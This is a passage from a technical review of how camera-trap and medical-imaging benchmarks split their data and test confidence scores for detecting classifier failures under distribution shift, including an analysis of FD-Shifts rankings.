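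The network would then have been trained on a picture of the same animal in nearly the same pose, taken a second earlier or later, with the correct label. It could classify the test frame correctly by matching it to the training frame, even if it couldn't recognise the species in any other picture. The i.i.d. test set would have too few failures and too many correct predictions with high confidence. Part of the apparent effect of a new camera would come only from losing these duplicates.

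Koh and colleagues prevent this by keeping each burst within one set and testing on different days. Beery and colleagues also separate their training and test pictures by day. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much a careless split would inflate accuracy on these datasets.

Jaeger and colleagues' 1,000 validation images are a smaller concern. If they drew the images individually, some would have near-duplicates in the remaining i.i.d. test set. But validation images only serve to choose a few training settings, so the network can't memorise them.

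Even a split by day leaves the same background in training and test pictures, and the same fox may come back every night. An i.i.d. test set should have this similarity, but when dates are assigned randomly, the test days lie among the training days, so the result doesn't show how the classifier will do at the same camera next year. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) divides each camera's pictures into time intervals to study this question. One camera has 15,134 images of 17 classes in 25 intervals, and another has 2,507 images of seven classes in seven intervals.

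### When new cameras are not harder

Jaeger and colleagues found a small drop in accuracy on the new iWildCam cameras for their convolutional network, a ResNet-50, which classified 76.2% of the i.i.d. test images and 73.2% of the shifted ones correctly. Their vision transformer was slightly more accurate on the new cameras (74.0%) than on the i.i.d. test images (72.8%). The results of Beery and colleagues would suggest a large drop. For both networks, the maximum softmax probability separated failures from correct predictions at least as well on the new cameras as on the i.i.d. test images.

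The transformer's advantage of 1.2 points may be due to chance. Koh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 three times, and its accuracy on the shifted test set had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Jaeger and colleagues report an average over five runs, which would still have a standard error of about 1.1 points if the transformer varied as much. The reversal also depends on the training settings. When Jaeger and colleagues trained the transformer with dropout and a higher learning rate, and averaged over dropout passes, it scored 68.0% on the i.i.d. images and 59.7% on the new cameras. In a separate table on rounding errors, they give 62.1% for a transformer on the i.i.d. images, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the 72.8% figure.

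The class mix is another possible explanation. An error rate is an average over the classes in which common classes count for more. If $\pi_c$ is the share of test images that belong to class $c$, and $e_c$ is the classifier's error rate on that class, the overall error rate is $e=\sum_c\pi_c e_c$. With a prime for the new cameras, the difference between the two test sets is

$$e'-e=\sum_c(\pi'_c-\pi_c)\,e_c+\sum_c\pi'_c\,(e'_c-e_c).$$

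The first sum is the effect of the change in class mix, and the second is the effect of the change in each class's error rate. Suppose that 30% of the frames from the old cameras are empty, and that the classifier gets 10% of the empty frames and 35% of the animal frames wrong. Its overall error rate is 27.5%. At the new cameras, it gets 15% of the empty frames and 40% of the animal frames wrong, but 60% of the frames are empty. The overall error rate falls to 25%, because the change in class mix lowers it by 7.5 points, while the higher error rates on each class raise it by only 5.

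Something like this could well happen in iWildCam, where about 34% of images are empty and the share varies between cameras. Koh and colleagues' network correctly classified 71.6% of the images from the shifted test cameras but only 62.7% of those from the shifted validation cameras. They attribute part of the difference to the validation cameras having fewer empty frames. The two i.i.d. sets come from the same cameras on randomly assigned days, but accuracy still differs by almost seven points between them (82.5% on validation and 75.7% on test), which is more than the four points between the i.i.d. and shifted test sets.

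Accuracy can be high even when a classifier fails on rare species, so Koh and colleagues prefer macro F1. F1 combines precision (the share of pictures labelled as a species that really show it) with recall (the share of that species' pictures that the classifier finds). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over classes, so a species with 20 pictures counts as much as "empty". A classifier that always answered "empty" would be right on 34% of the full dataset but would have a macro F1 of only about 0.3 out of 100.

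For Koh and colleagues' ResNet-50, macro F1 fell from 47.0 on the i.i.d. test set to 31.0 on the shifted one, while accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. The new cameras thus seem considerably harder than they do from accuracy alone, mostly because of less common animals. However, the two macro F1 scores aren't fully comparable, because each covers only the classes present in its test set, and the classes differ between the two sets.

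This imbalance also affects failure detection. Class $c$ accounts for a share $\pi_c e_c/e$ of all failures, where $\pi_c$ is its share of the images, $e_c$ its error rate and $e$ the overall error rate. A confidence score can therefore do well by catching animals mistaken for empty frames and empty frames mistaken for animals, even if it is badly overconfident on rare cats. If two confidence scores rank differently on the i.i.d. and shifted test sets, the cause may be the new backgrounds or a different share of empty frames.

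The number of training cameras probably also matters. Beery and colleagues used ten and Koh and colleagues used 243, so a new iWildCam camera is more likely to resemble one in the training set.

A direct way to measure the effect of new cameras is to keep the test images fixed and change the training data. One network trains without images from the test cameras, and another trains with some images from those cameras. Both classify the same remaining images, so the difficulty of those images affects both networks. Koh and colleagues recommend this comparison in general but didn't run it on iWildCam. They expected the randomly assigned cameras to be about equally difficult, though they also note that the cameras vary a lot and suggest the comparison for future work.

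Researchers can also change the class mix on purpose. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tests conformal prediction, where a classifier outputs a set of classes that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. Its iWildCam experiments include one setting with only the natural difference between cameras and another that also changes the class frequencies artificially. A failure detection benchmark could compare confidence scores in both settings.

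### Held-out subclasses

Jaeger and colleagues also use test sets with more controlled shifts. The table shows the accuracies of the networks used for their maximum softmax probability results. The convolutional network is a ResNet-50 on iWildCam and BREEDS and a VGG-13 on the CIFAR datasets.

| Dataset and shift | Shifted images | Convolutional network, i.i.d. / shifted | Vision transformer, i.i.d. / shifted |
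|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new cameras | 42,791 | 76.2% / 73.2% | 72.8% / 74.0% |
| BREEDS Entity-13, unseen subclasses | 167,592 | 92.7% / 63.6% | 97.9% / 75.9% |
| CIFAR-100 superclasses, unseen subclasses | 11,400 | – / 56.5% | – / 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 750,000 | 94.3% / 72.8% | 98.8% / 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 750,000 | 75.1% / 47.4% | 91.6% / 77.0% |

*BREEDS* (2020) groups ImageNet classes into broader ones. A classifier trains on some members of each broad class and is tested on the others. In the version with 30 broad classes, for example, the training snakes are green mambas, king snakes, garter snakes and thunder snakes, while the test snakes include boa constrictors and rock pythons. Jaeger and colleagues chose Entity-13, which has 13 broad classes. It had no i.i.d. test set, so they held out 10,000 training images, 1,000 for validation and 9,000 for testing.

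Both test sets consist of ImageNet photographs, so people took and collected the pictures in about the same way. However, some new subclasses differ more than others from those in the training set. Among the hoofed animals in the 30-class version, the training set has gazelles, zebras, llamas and oxen, and the shifted test set has hartebeests, hippopotamuses, hogs and warthogs. A hartebeest looks much like a gazelle, but a hippopotamus looks like none of the training animals and often stands in water. A single accuracy figure averages over these easy and hard cases.

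Jaeger and colleagues started from a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, the source of the BREEDS photographs. Its pretraining data therefore probably included many of the "unseen" subclasses, although not under the broad labels. This overlap may partly explain why its accuracy dropped less.

CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 superclasses of five classes each. Jaeger and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the superclass and held out one random class from each. They dropped "vehicles 2" because it overlaps with "vehicles 1"; for instance, streetcars are in "vehicles 2" while buses and trains are in "vehicles 1". This left 19 superclasses, with 38,000 training images and 11,400 images of held-out classes.

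Other class boundaries are still unclear. Wolves belong to "large carnivores" and foxes to "medium-sized mammals". If wolves are the held-out class, grouping them with foxes is a sensible guess, but the benchmark counts it as a failure. It then penalizes a confidence score for giving this guess a high value, even though the failure results from an arbitrary label boundary.

The accuracies of 75.1% and 56.5% that Jaeger and colleagues list under CIFAR-100 come from different networks, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of the shift. The first network classifies images into 100 classes and the second into 19 superclasses. They list no i.i.d. test set for the superclass network, so the drop due to the unseen subclasses is unknown.

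### Synthetic corruptions

For corruption shift, Jaeger and colleagues applied Hendrycks and Dietterich's 15 types of corruption, each at five strengths, to the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images. This produces 75 corrupted versions of each image, so each dataset's 10,000 test images become 750,000.

This is the most controlled of the shifts. The objects, labels and class mix stay the same, so software damage explains almost all of the VGG-13's drop from 94.3% to 72.8% on CIFAR-10. The comparison is slightly inexact because Jaeger and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the original test images for validation, but the count of 750,000 implies that the corruption test set still includes the damaged versions of those images.

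The large number of images is somewhat misleading, because we learn less about a confidence score from 75 versions of one frog photo than from photos of 75 different frogs. The average over five strengths of damage also combines images that are barely changed with others that a person might struggle to recognise, so two confidence scores can tie on average even if one is better under light damage and the other under heavy damage. Very strong damage can also erase the evidence for the label. Failure is then almost unavoidable, and the confidence score only has to be low for badly damaged images.

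Researchers disagree about how well these results carry over to real shifts. Koh and colleagues cite studies in which robustness to corruptions did not extend to a change of dataset, but also a case where training with artificial blur helped on photographs that were really blurry. Artificial blur may therefore be a fair substitute for condensation on a lens, but it can't simulate moving a camera to a valley with different plants and animals.

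### Newer camera-trap datasets and studies of confidence

Some natural-shift datasets change more factors than iWildCam does. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) tested classifiers in a new region whose species only partly matched those in training. *WildIng* (2026) uses pictures from the African savanna and the American Southwest, which differ in habitat, cameras and species. The images are also prepared differently, since the savanna pictures are crops that show a single animal. This is a demanding test of whether a method works on another continent, but if a confidence score fails, it is hard to tell which of these changes is responsible.

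*SatoyamaCT* (2026), a collection of night-time infrared pictures from Japanese farm and forest land, treats region, camera placement, image modality and illumination as separate kinds of shift within one dataset. It reports AURC and calibration error along with classification performance. Among the recent camera-trap datasets discussed here, it comes closest to a failure detection benchmark. Unlike the iWildCam split, its separate shifts could help show whether a confidence score performs worse because of a new region or only because of poor light.

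Most other recent work on confidence in camera-trap images has different aims. *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026), on animals in African tropical forests, measures calibration because field teams may use the confidence scores to decide which pictures to review. But a review queue depends on the order of the scores, which calibration doesn't measure. The paper also reports balanced accuracy, which gives each of its 64 classes equal weight. *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (2026) combines classifier confidences with manual labels in a statistical model of deer body condition, without filtering predictions.

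Developers of field systems now often acknowledge that testing at familiar cameras is not enough. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), which describes a system that sends wildlife alerts within seconds, argues that a model needs testing at unseen sites before anyone relies on it. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) presents a detector for 31 classes of British wildlife and warns that such models learn "the cameras as much as the animals". It reports the detector's confidence on test images and the number flagged for review, but does not compare the predictions with manual labels. These figures show how much work reviewers would have, but not how many of the detector's mistakes they would find.

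## How are medical imaging datasets split?

A scanned slide of tissue is too large for a classifier to process at once, so researchers cut it into thousands of small squares called patches. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections, and one patient may have several scans. Medical images therefore belong to larger units. A patch belongs to a slide, the slide to a patient, the patient to a hospital and the hospital to a country. Benchmark makers have to decide which of these units to keep whole when they divide images into training and test sets, and their choice determines what "i.i.d." means.

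### What stays on one side of the split

Test images can accurately be called held-out whether a team splits the dataset by patch or by patient. If patches are assigned at random, pieces of the same tumour end up in both the training and the test set, so the classifier is tested on slides it has partly seen, with labels, during training. Assigning patients at random ensures that every test image shows a new person, but the training and test images still share the same staff, equipment and tissue staining.

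| Unit kept whole | What is new in the test images | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | another part of the same tissue | accuracy on the rest of a partly labelled slide |
| Slide | another piece of tissue, perhaps from a known patient | accuracy on further slides |
| Patient | another person | accuracy on the hospital's next patients |
| Scanner | the equipment | accuracy after a change of machine |
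| Hospital | patients, equipment and working methods | accuracy at a new site |
| Country | usually also the population and who labels the images | accuracy in another health system |

Scanners have no fixed place in this order, since one hospital may own several and two hospitals may own the same model. The i.i.d. accuracy from a split by patch doesn't measure how accurate the model is on new patients, though a doctor who reads it will probably assume it does.

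### Camelyon17

Camelyon17 consists of scanned lymph node slides from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. For WILDS, Koh and colleagues used 50 slides, ten from each hospital, and cut them into patches of 96 by 96 pixels. The classifier decides whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour.

| Set | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 | 30 | 302,436 |
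| I.i.d. validation | the same 3 | the same 30 | 33,560 |
| Shifted validation | a fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
| Shifted test | a fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

The i.i.d. patches come from the same slides as the training patches. Koh and colleagues provided no i.i.d. test set, because in practice nobody has labels for only a random sample of a slide's patches. Jaeger and colleagues needed one, so they evidently used the i.i.d. validation patches, minus 1,000 that they kept for validation, as they did with iWildCam. This left 32,560 i.i.d. test patches. They used all 85,054 patches of the shifted test set.

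The training set contains about 90% of the patches from the 30 slides, or about 10,000 per slide on average. The classifier has therefore learned from the same staining and scanner, and often the same tumour, that it sees in an i.i.d. test patch. Its i.i.d. accuracy of 94.0% probably overestimates its accuracy on new patients at the same three hospitals. These splits contain no unseen slides from the training hospitals, so they can't show how large the difference is. The dataset includes slide labels, so a future benchmark could measure it by holding out one or two slides from each hospital.

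Evaluations of confidence scores have the same problem, because a score that detects failures well on i.i.d. patches could still miss them in a new patient. On slides that resemble the training data, many failures may be patches at the edge of a tumour, where the classifier's confidence is low. An unfamiliar stain can cause high-confidence mistakes, which are much harder to detect.

The drop from 94.0% to 73.9% at the fifth hospital therefore has at least two causes, the new slides and the new hospital. Koh and colleagues chose this hospital for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive. Their own network classified 93.2% of the i.i.d. patches correctly, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. If they had swapped the two unseen hospitals, the benchmark would have shown a much milder shift. When they moved one slide from the fifth hospital into the training set,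 accuracy on that hospital's other nine slides was about 83%, so much of the loss seems to come from the network's unfamiliarity with the hospital and not from tissue that is harder to classify.

The number of patches also makes the results look more precise than they are. If a test set has $n$ patches, with $m$ from each slide, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the classifier's success on two patches from the same slide, the set is worth about

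$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent patches when the aim is to estimate accuracy. The ten slides from the fifth hospital supply about 8,505 patches each. With a correlation of only 0.05, a figure chosen for illustration, the 85,054 patches are worth about 200. The standard error of an accuracy of 73.9% then grows from 0.15 percentage points to about 3. Comparisons between two confidence scores suffer less, because both face the same slides, but they still describe a single hospital. The ranking of scores changes between the i.i.d. and shifted patches, and results vary so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten of them for their convolutional network.

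*Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology* reports that the uncertainty measures it covers work well on familiar data but less well on data from a new medical centre and on tumour subtypes that are rare in training. Rare subtypes can appear without any change of hospital.

### Failure detection without a shift

Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, using only test data from the training domain. The datasets cover several kinds of imaging and include both two-class and multi-class tasks. None of the advanced methods consistently beat the softmax baseline. Bernhardt and colleagues also conclude that a method can improve at OOD detection or calibration without improving at catching ordinary mistakes.

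This design shows that the baseline holds up even under the conditions for which researchers developed many misclassification detectors, but it can't show what happens at a new hospital. Bungert and his co-authors, whose own benchmark followed a year later, object that the comparison doesn't account for how some methods affect the classifier's accuracy.

A test set may not be i.i.d. with the training set even when both come from the same dataset. OCTMNIST is a set of retinal scans in MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical image datasets with official splits. Kalita and Singh found that OCTMNIST's official splits have different class proportions. Networks trained on these scans made many wrong predictions that did not change when the image was slightly altered, for example by blur or a small rotation. Correcting for the class proportions removed about 40% of the gap between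 the networks' accuracy and the stability of their predictions.

The official split of PathMNIST, the collection's set of bowel tissue patches, is a larger problem because the test patches come from a different clinical centre than the training patches. Steinmetz and colleagues (2026) list PathMNIST among their internal test sets in *FailCatcher*. If they kept the official split, that "internal" result already includes a change of clinical centre. They also use external test sets, such as abdominal scans from another source for an organ classifier. According to Kalita and Singh's summary, this benchmark found no single confidence score that was best across settings.

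### Adding shifts to four datasets

In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) built shifted test sets from public data and reported each kind of shift separately. They created corruption shifts by altering brightness and adding motion blur, noise and elastic distortion. Their "acquisition shift" is a domain shift in this report's terms, and their "manifestation shift" is an unseen-subclass shift.

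The table gives the AURC of the maximum softmax probability in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Dataset | Images held out for the shifts | I.i.d. | Corruption | Domain | Unseen subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | one of two source datasets | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | – |
| Skin lesions | one of two hospitals; keratosis-type lesions | 0.544 | 0.913 | 0.799 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 10 of 51 imaging batches | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | – |
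| Lung nodules on CT | spiky nodules; nodules with low texture ratings | 6.69 | 8.18 | – | 12.1 |

No published method beat the maximum softmax probability across all tests, although averaging it over dropout passes improved it on most tasks. Bungert and colleagues judge the systems too unreliable for clinical use. The earlier benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues included Camelyon17, although Bungert and colleagues write that it had no biomedical task and present their own study as the first of its kind in biomedicine.

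On the skin lesion data, AURC depends heavily on what is held out. Testing on images from an unseen hospital raises it only from 0.54% to 0.80%, while testing on unseen lesion types raises it to 49%, about what guessing between "benign" and "malignant" would give. The held-out benign lesions have the rough skin and irregular shapes that the classifier had learned to associate with malignant ones. The held-out type that the benchmark labels malignant is actinic keratosis. Classifying it as benign is a dangerous mistake, but doctors don't all call it malignant and often describe it as precancerous.

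A hospital shift can change the patients and the labels as well as the equipment. When Bungert and colleagues held out the images from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, some of the malignant lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training set and looked benign. The classifier confidently called some of them benign. The difference in appearance may have come from the camera or from the selection of patients. The chest X-ray datasets get most of their labels from software that processes doctors' reports. This software differs between datasets, so a new source can also change what counts as a correct answer.

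Averaging over several shifts of one kind hides some of the differences between them. DeVries and Taylor's method, which trains a network to output its own confidence, gave the best score when the New York hospital was held out but fell behind other scores when a hospital in Barcelona was held out. On the chest X-rays, dropout made every score worse on darkened images and better on brightened ones. A benchmark with only one of these hospitals, or only one direction of brightness, would have given a clear but misleading result.

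On the benchmark's skin lesion data, Monte Carlo dropout and ordinary softmax have the same results to three digits in all four columns. Averaging over dropout passes should change at least some of the probabilities, so dropout was probably inactive in that network at test time, and these results don't show whether it helps. For the lung nodules, the benchmark takes five neighbouring slices of each nodule. These slices are nearly identical, so a split has to put all five in the same set.

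### A new country and a more severe disease

Band, Rudner and colleagues studied photographs of the retina in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2021). Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina from diabetes and can lead to blindness. Doctors grade it as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. The classifier only has to decide whether the disease is at least moderate.

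For the country shift, Band and colleagues trained on EyePACS, a dataset from the United States, and tested on APTOS, a dataset from India. Patients, cameras and the doctors who assign the grades all change together. The result is useful to someone who wants to use a classifier trained on American data in India, but it can't show which of these changes makes a confidence score perform badly.

For the severity shift, the classifier was trained only on eyes with at most moderate disease, and the severe and proliferative cases formed the shifted test set. Every image in this set has the same correct answer, so a classifier that reported disease in every eye would score 100%. The test therefore cannot measure false alarms, only whether the classifier misses the worst cases and whether its confidence is low when it does. The shifted images may not be harder to classify, because advanced damage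 is often easier to see than damage in a borderline moderate case.

Band and colleagues evaluated the methods by simulating referral to a specialist. They referred the least certain cases and measured performance on the rest, increasing the share of referred cases step by step. This resembles a risk-coverage curve and matches how a screening programme might use a confidence score.

### Failure detection for segmentation

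A segmentation network outlines an organ or a tumour, so its answer is rarely just right or wrong. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, measure it with the Dice score, which compares the predicted region $A$ with the reference region $B$:

$$\text{Dice}(A,B)=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}.$$

The Dice score is 1 if the predicted and reference regions match perfectly and 0 if they don't overlap. The error of a scan is one minus its Dice score, and AURC averages this graded error instead of a yes-or-no failure. Zenk and colleagues split every dataset by patient. This matters for the heart data because each patient contributes two images from different phases of the heartbeat.

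| 3D dataset | Shift | I.i.d. test cases | Shifted test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | more low-grade tumours | 50 | 50 |
| Heart | scanners from other makers | 60 | 390 |
| Prostate | other institutions | 6 | 86 |
| Covid-19 lung lesions | other institutions | 39 | 70 |
| Kidney tumour | none | 122 | 0 |

They also include a simplified 2D brain tumour dataset with 313 test images and four artificially corrupted versions of each.

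Zenk and colleagues report one AURC per dataset for each method, so they appear to have scored the i.i.d. and shifted scans together. If so, the kidney result comes entirely from i.i.d. scans, while the prostate result comes almost entirely from shifted ones, since only 6 of the 92 prostate test cases are i.i.d. A method that does well on the kidney data and badly on the prostate data may have trouble with shift, with prostates, or with a training set of only 26 prostate cases. The design can show which method is robust across mixed collections, but not how a shift changes the ranking.

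One method that did well nearly everywhere trains five networks and uses the average Dice score between pairs of their segmentations as the confidence score. A Mahalanobis distance came first on most datasets at telling shifted scans from i.i.d. ones, but it was not among the best at finding bad segmentations. Some scans from new hospitals are easy to segment, and some familiar ones are hard, particularly in the Covid-19 and kidney data.

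The Covid-19 and prostate collections combine scans that different groups outlined independently. Zenk and colleagues acknowledge that these groups may have drawn the outlines differently. In one Covid-19 example, the networks found most of the lesions but still received a low Dice score, possibly because the reference outlines followed a different convention. Zenk and colleagues expect only a limited effect on the ranking, since every method is scored against the same reference outlines.

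### Benchmarks that grade shift detection

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod and colleagues (2025) combine 14 datasets into three medical benchmarks and sort the test images into covariate-shifted, near-OOD and far-OOD sets. They test 24 post-hoc methods, which compute a score from an already trained network, and find that conclusions from large OOD benchmarks of everyday photographs do not carry over to medical images.

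One of the three benchmarks uses MIDOG, a collection for finding dividing cells in tumour tissue. According to the supplement to *OpenMIBOOD*, it has 503 slide images in ten domains. In such data, the boundary between covariate shift and near-OOD is partly a matter of definition. A dividing cell in a new type of tumour is still a dividing cell, so for a classifier of dividing cells, the new tumour type is a covariate shift as this report uses the term, even if a benchmark labels it near-OOD. A method's grade depends on these labels, not on whether the classifier's answer is right.

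*CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines shift more narrowly, by one scanner setting at a time. It starts with CT scans of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer and trains networks to predict how long a patient will survive or remain free of recurrence. For each setting, the training set and 100 i.i.d. test patients come from scans with the more common group of values, and 100 shifted test patients come from scans with the other group.

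| Setting | Training patients | I.i.d. values | Shifted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel spacing (mm) | 1,293 | 0.976–1.172 | 0.805–0.969 |
| Exposure time (ms) | 1,288 | 1,000 | 1,831–2,289 |
| Slice thickness (mm) | 1,200 | 2 | 2.5 |
| X-ray tube current | 1,541 | 300 | 305–490 |

Splitting scans by an acquisition setting comes closer to isolating a cause than holding out a whole hospital does. But the setting may also change with the machine or the year, and the scans date from 2005 to 2017, so the patients in the two groups may differ as well. Some i.i.d. and shifted scans also have nearly the same setting. For example, a scan with a pixel spacing of 0.976 mm is i.i.d., but one with 0.969 mm is shifted. Zhao and colleagues resample all scans to a common resolution before passing them to the network, which probably removes part of the difference they want to detect.

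Survival predictions generally got worse on the shifted scans, as measured by the concordance index, which is roughly the share of comparable patient pairs that the network puts in the right order of risk. For some outcomes, the test sets are too small for firm conclusions. Only 134 of the 2,366 patients had a recurrence in the nearby lymph nodes, so a random test set of 100 patients would contain about six such cases.

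Several standard OOD detectors did worse than chance at telling shifted scans from i.i.d. ones. The energy score, computed from the logits, had an average AUROC of 0.41, so the shifted scans tended to score as more in-distribution than the i.i.d. ones, possibly because they are often better images. They have finer pixels, longer exposures or a stronger tube current, and the last two reduce noise. Shift is easy to confuse with degradation because corruption benchmarks degrade every shifted image.

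Zhao and colleagues propose their own baseline, HazardDev. For each time interval $t_i$, it subtracts the average predicted hazard in training, $\bar h(t_i)$, from the hazard predicted for the patient:

$$\text{HazardDev}(x)=\sum_i \left(h(t_i\mid x)-\bar h(t_i)\right).$$

The hazard is the risk of an event in an interval for a patient who has had none so far. The formula ranks patients by total predicted hazard, because it takes no absolute value and the training averages are the same for everyone. A patient with an unusually good prognosis would therefore count as the most typical. The baseline may still separate the two groups of scans, but it doesn't measure distance from the training data in both directions.

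### What the designs can support

| Study | What its makers hold out | What they grade |
|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues, on Camelyon17 | one hospital; the i.i.d. patches share slides with training | classification failures |
| Bernhardt and colleagues | no shifted source | classification failures |
| Bungert and colleagues | hospitals, source datasets, batches and disease variants | classification failures |
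| Band and colleagues | one country; the two worst disease grades | performance after referral |
| Zenk and colleagues | institutions and scanner makers; mostly high-grade brain tumours in training | graded segmentation errors |
| Gutbrod and colleagues | datasets at increasing distance from training | detection of the shift |
| Zhao and colleagues | one range of a scanner setting | detection of the shift, and survival prediction |

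The most consistent finding is that elaborate confidence scores rarely beat softmax scores for medical classification, with or without a shift. Two of the studies behind it are not fully independent, because Bungert and Jaeger worked on both and reused the same evaluation approach. Their agreement with Bernhardt and colleagues, who worked separately and used other datasets, is stronger evidence than their agreement with each other. OpenMIBOOD and CURE-OOD cannot confirm or refute the finding because they do not evaluate the detection of classification failures.

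In all of these benchmarks, the makers choose the shift in advance. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* instead follows a deployed segmentation model on clinical scans from 73 sites in eight countries and tests whether confidence scores detect its actual failures. This is closer to what a hospital needs, but a good model fails rarely, so people have to inspect many scans to find enough failures. They may have to search again after each model update.

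## Do the same confidence scores win on i.i.d. and shifted data?

A team choosing a confidence score usually has labelled images only from its own cameras or hospital. It can find out which score works best on those images, but that score also has to work well after a shift. Jaeger and colleagues used their benchmark, FD-Shifts (preprint 2022, ICLR 2023), to test whether it does.

### The FD-Shifts comparison

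FD-Shifts trains classifiers on six datasets. Five have at least one covariate shift: new cameras for iWildCam, a new hospital for Camelyon17, unseen subclasses for BREEDS, corruptions for CIFAR-10, and both corruptions and unseen subclasses for CIFAR-100. The sixth, SVHN, has none. The benchmark therefore has six i.i.d. test sets and six covariate-shifted ones. It also includes images of new classes, where the results look quite different.

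Jaeger and colleagues tested 12 scores with convolutional networks. Maximum softmax probability, maximum logit and predictive entropy need only one ordinary pass through the network. Five scores use Monte Carlo dropout: the same three scores computed after averaging the network's outputs over passes, the average entropy of the individual passes, and the disagreement between passes. The other four, which need special training, are ConfidNet, the Deep Gamblers reservation, DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence, and the dropout-averaged softmax probability of a network trained with the Deep Gamblers objective.

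The vision transformer experiments cover the eight scores that need no special training, plus the Mahalanobis distance. There are no results for ConfidNet or Deep Gamblers on a transformer, or for the Mahalanobis distance on a convolutional network. Most results are averages over five training runs, but the convolutional networks were trained ten times on Camelyon17 and only twice on BREEDS.

An old baseline can win because the newer methods were badly implemented. To rule this out, Jaeger and colleagues compared their versions with the published results. On CIFAR-10, for example, their Deep Gamblers network had an error rate of 4.94% at full coverage and 0.54% at 80% coverage, compared with 6.12% and 0.66% in the original paper.

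Their main finding is that no published method beat the softmax baselines across the range of shifts. On every i.i.d. test set and every covariate shift, the maximum softmax probability, either plain or averaged over dropout passes, was the best score or close to it.

The better of the two baselines depends on the network. With convolutional networks, the dropout version had a lower (better) AURC than the plain version on all six i.i.d. sets and on five of the six shifted ones. With the transformer, it was better on five of the six i.i.d. sets but worse on all six shifted ones. A team that used i.i.d. images to choose between transformers with and without dropout would usually have picked the one that did worse on shifted images.

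Scores from OOD detection did worse. The Mahalanobis distance did worse than the transformer's plain softmax score on all 12 test sets. The maximum logit beat plain softmax under only one covariate shift with either type of network, and the margin was small. For the transformer on Camelyon17, the maximum logit's AURC (multiplied by 1,000) was 61.0, against 62.5 for plain softmax.

With convolutional networks, average entropy had a lower AURC than disagreement between dropout passes under all six covariate shifts. This also contradicts how researchers often interpret the two scores. They take disagreement as a sign that the model lacks knowledge and average entropy as a sign that the image itself is ambiguous, in which case disagreement should be the better score under shift.

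The finding has exceptions. ConfidNet had the lowest AURC of all 12 scores at the new hospital in Camelyon17. The Deep Gamblers objective also seems to help, though not through the reservation output it was designed to produce. The dropout-averaged softmax score of a Deep Gamblers network came first on both BREEDS test sets and all three CIFAR-100 test sets. The reservation score came first on only one of the 12 test sets, the i.i.d. patches of Camelyon17.

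### How closely the two rankings agree

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The table shows this correlation between the rankings of confidence scores on i.i.d. and shifted data, calculated from the published AURC results. It leaves out the unseen subclasses of CIFAR-100, which have no matching i.i.d. test set.

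| Dataset and shift | Convolutional network, 12 scores | Vision transformer, 9 scores |
|---|---|---|
| BREEDS, unseen subclasses | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 0.13 | −0.60 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | −0.14 | −0.39 |

Results on i.i.d. images are a good way to predict which confidence score will work best on new cameras in iWildCam, but they don't help predict which will work best on a new hospital in Camelyon17.

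Some of these numbers exaggerate small differences between the scores. On the i.i.d. images of CIFAR-10, all 12 scores for the convolutional network have an AURC (multiplied by 1,000) between 5.22 and 6.38. DeVries and Taylor's method ranks first with 5.22, only 0.01 ahead of the dropout softmax score. On the corrupted images, DeVries and Taylor's method ranks last, and this drop accounts for about half of the disagreement between the rankings.

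The scores are also not independent, because five of the transformer's nine come from the same dropout-trained network. If that network loses accuracy under a shift, all five fall in the ranking together. The correlation of −0.60 on CIFAR-10 mostly reflects one such shared drop rather than nine separate changes.

### Worse classifier or worse ranking?

A method can fall behind under shift because its classifier makes more mistakes or because its confidence score separates mistakes from correct predictions less well. AURC combines the two effects, so the table also gives accuracy and AUROC_f. Each cell shows the i.i.d. result followed by the shifted one.

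| Dataset and network | Confidence score | AURC × 1,000 | Accuracy (%) | AUROC_f (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, convolutional | Deep Gamblers reservation | 4.08 / 218 | 96.3 / 69.5 | 92.6 / 65.6 |
| | ConfidNet | 5.04 / 132 | 94.0 / 73.9 | 95.6 / 73.6 |
| | Maximum softmax | 10.1 / 143 | 94.0 / 73.9 | 89.2 / 71.2 |
| Camelyon17, transformer | Dropout softmax | 0.05 / 304 | 99.6 / 60.5 | 98.9 / 64.4 |
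| | Maximum softmax | 0.09 / 62.5 | 99.6 / 83.4 | 98.1 / 78.6 |
| iWildCam, convolutional | Dropout softmax | 52.6 / 65.9 | 77.4 / 72.7 | 90.2 / 91.4 |
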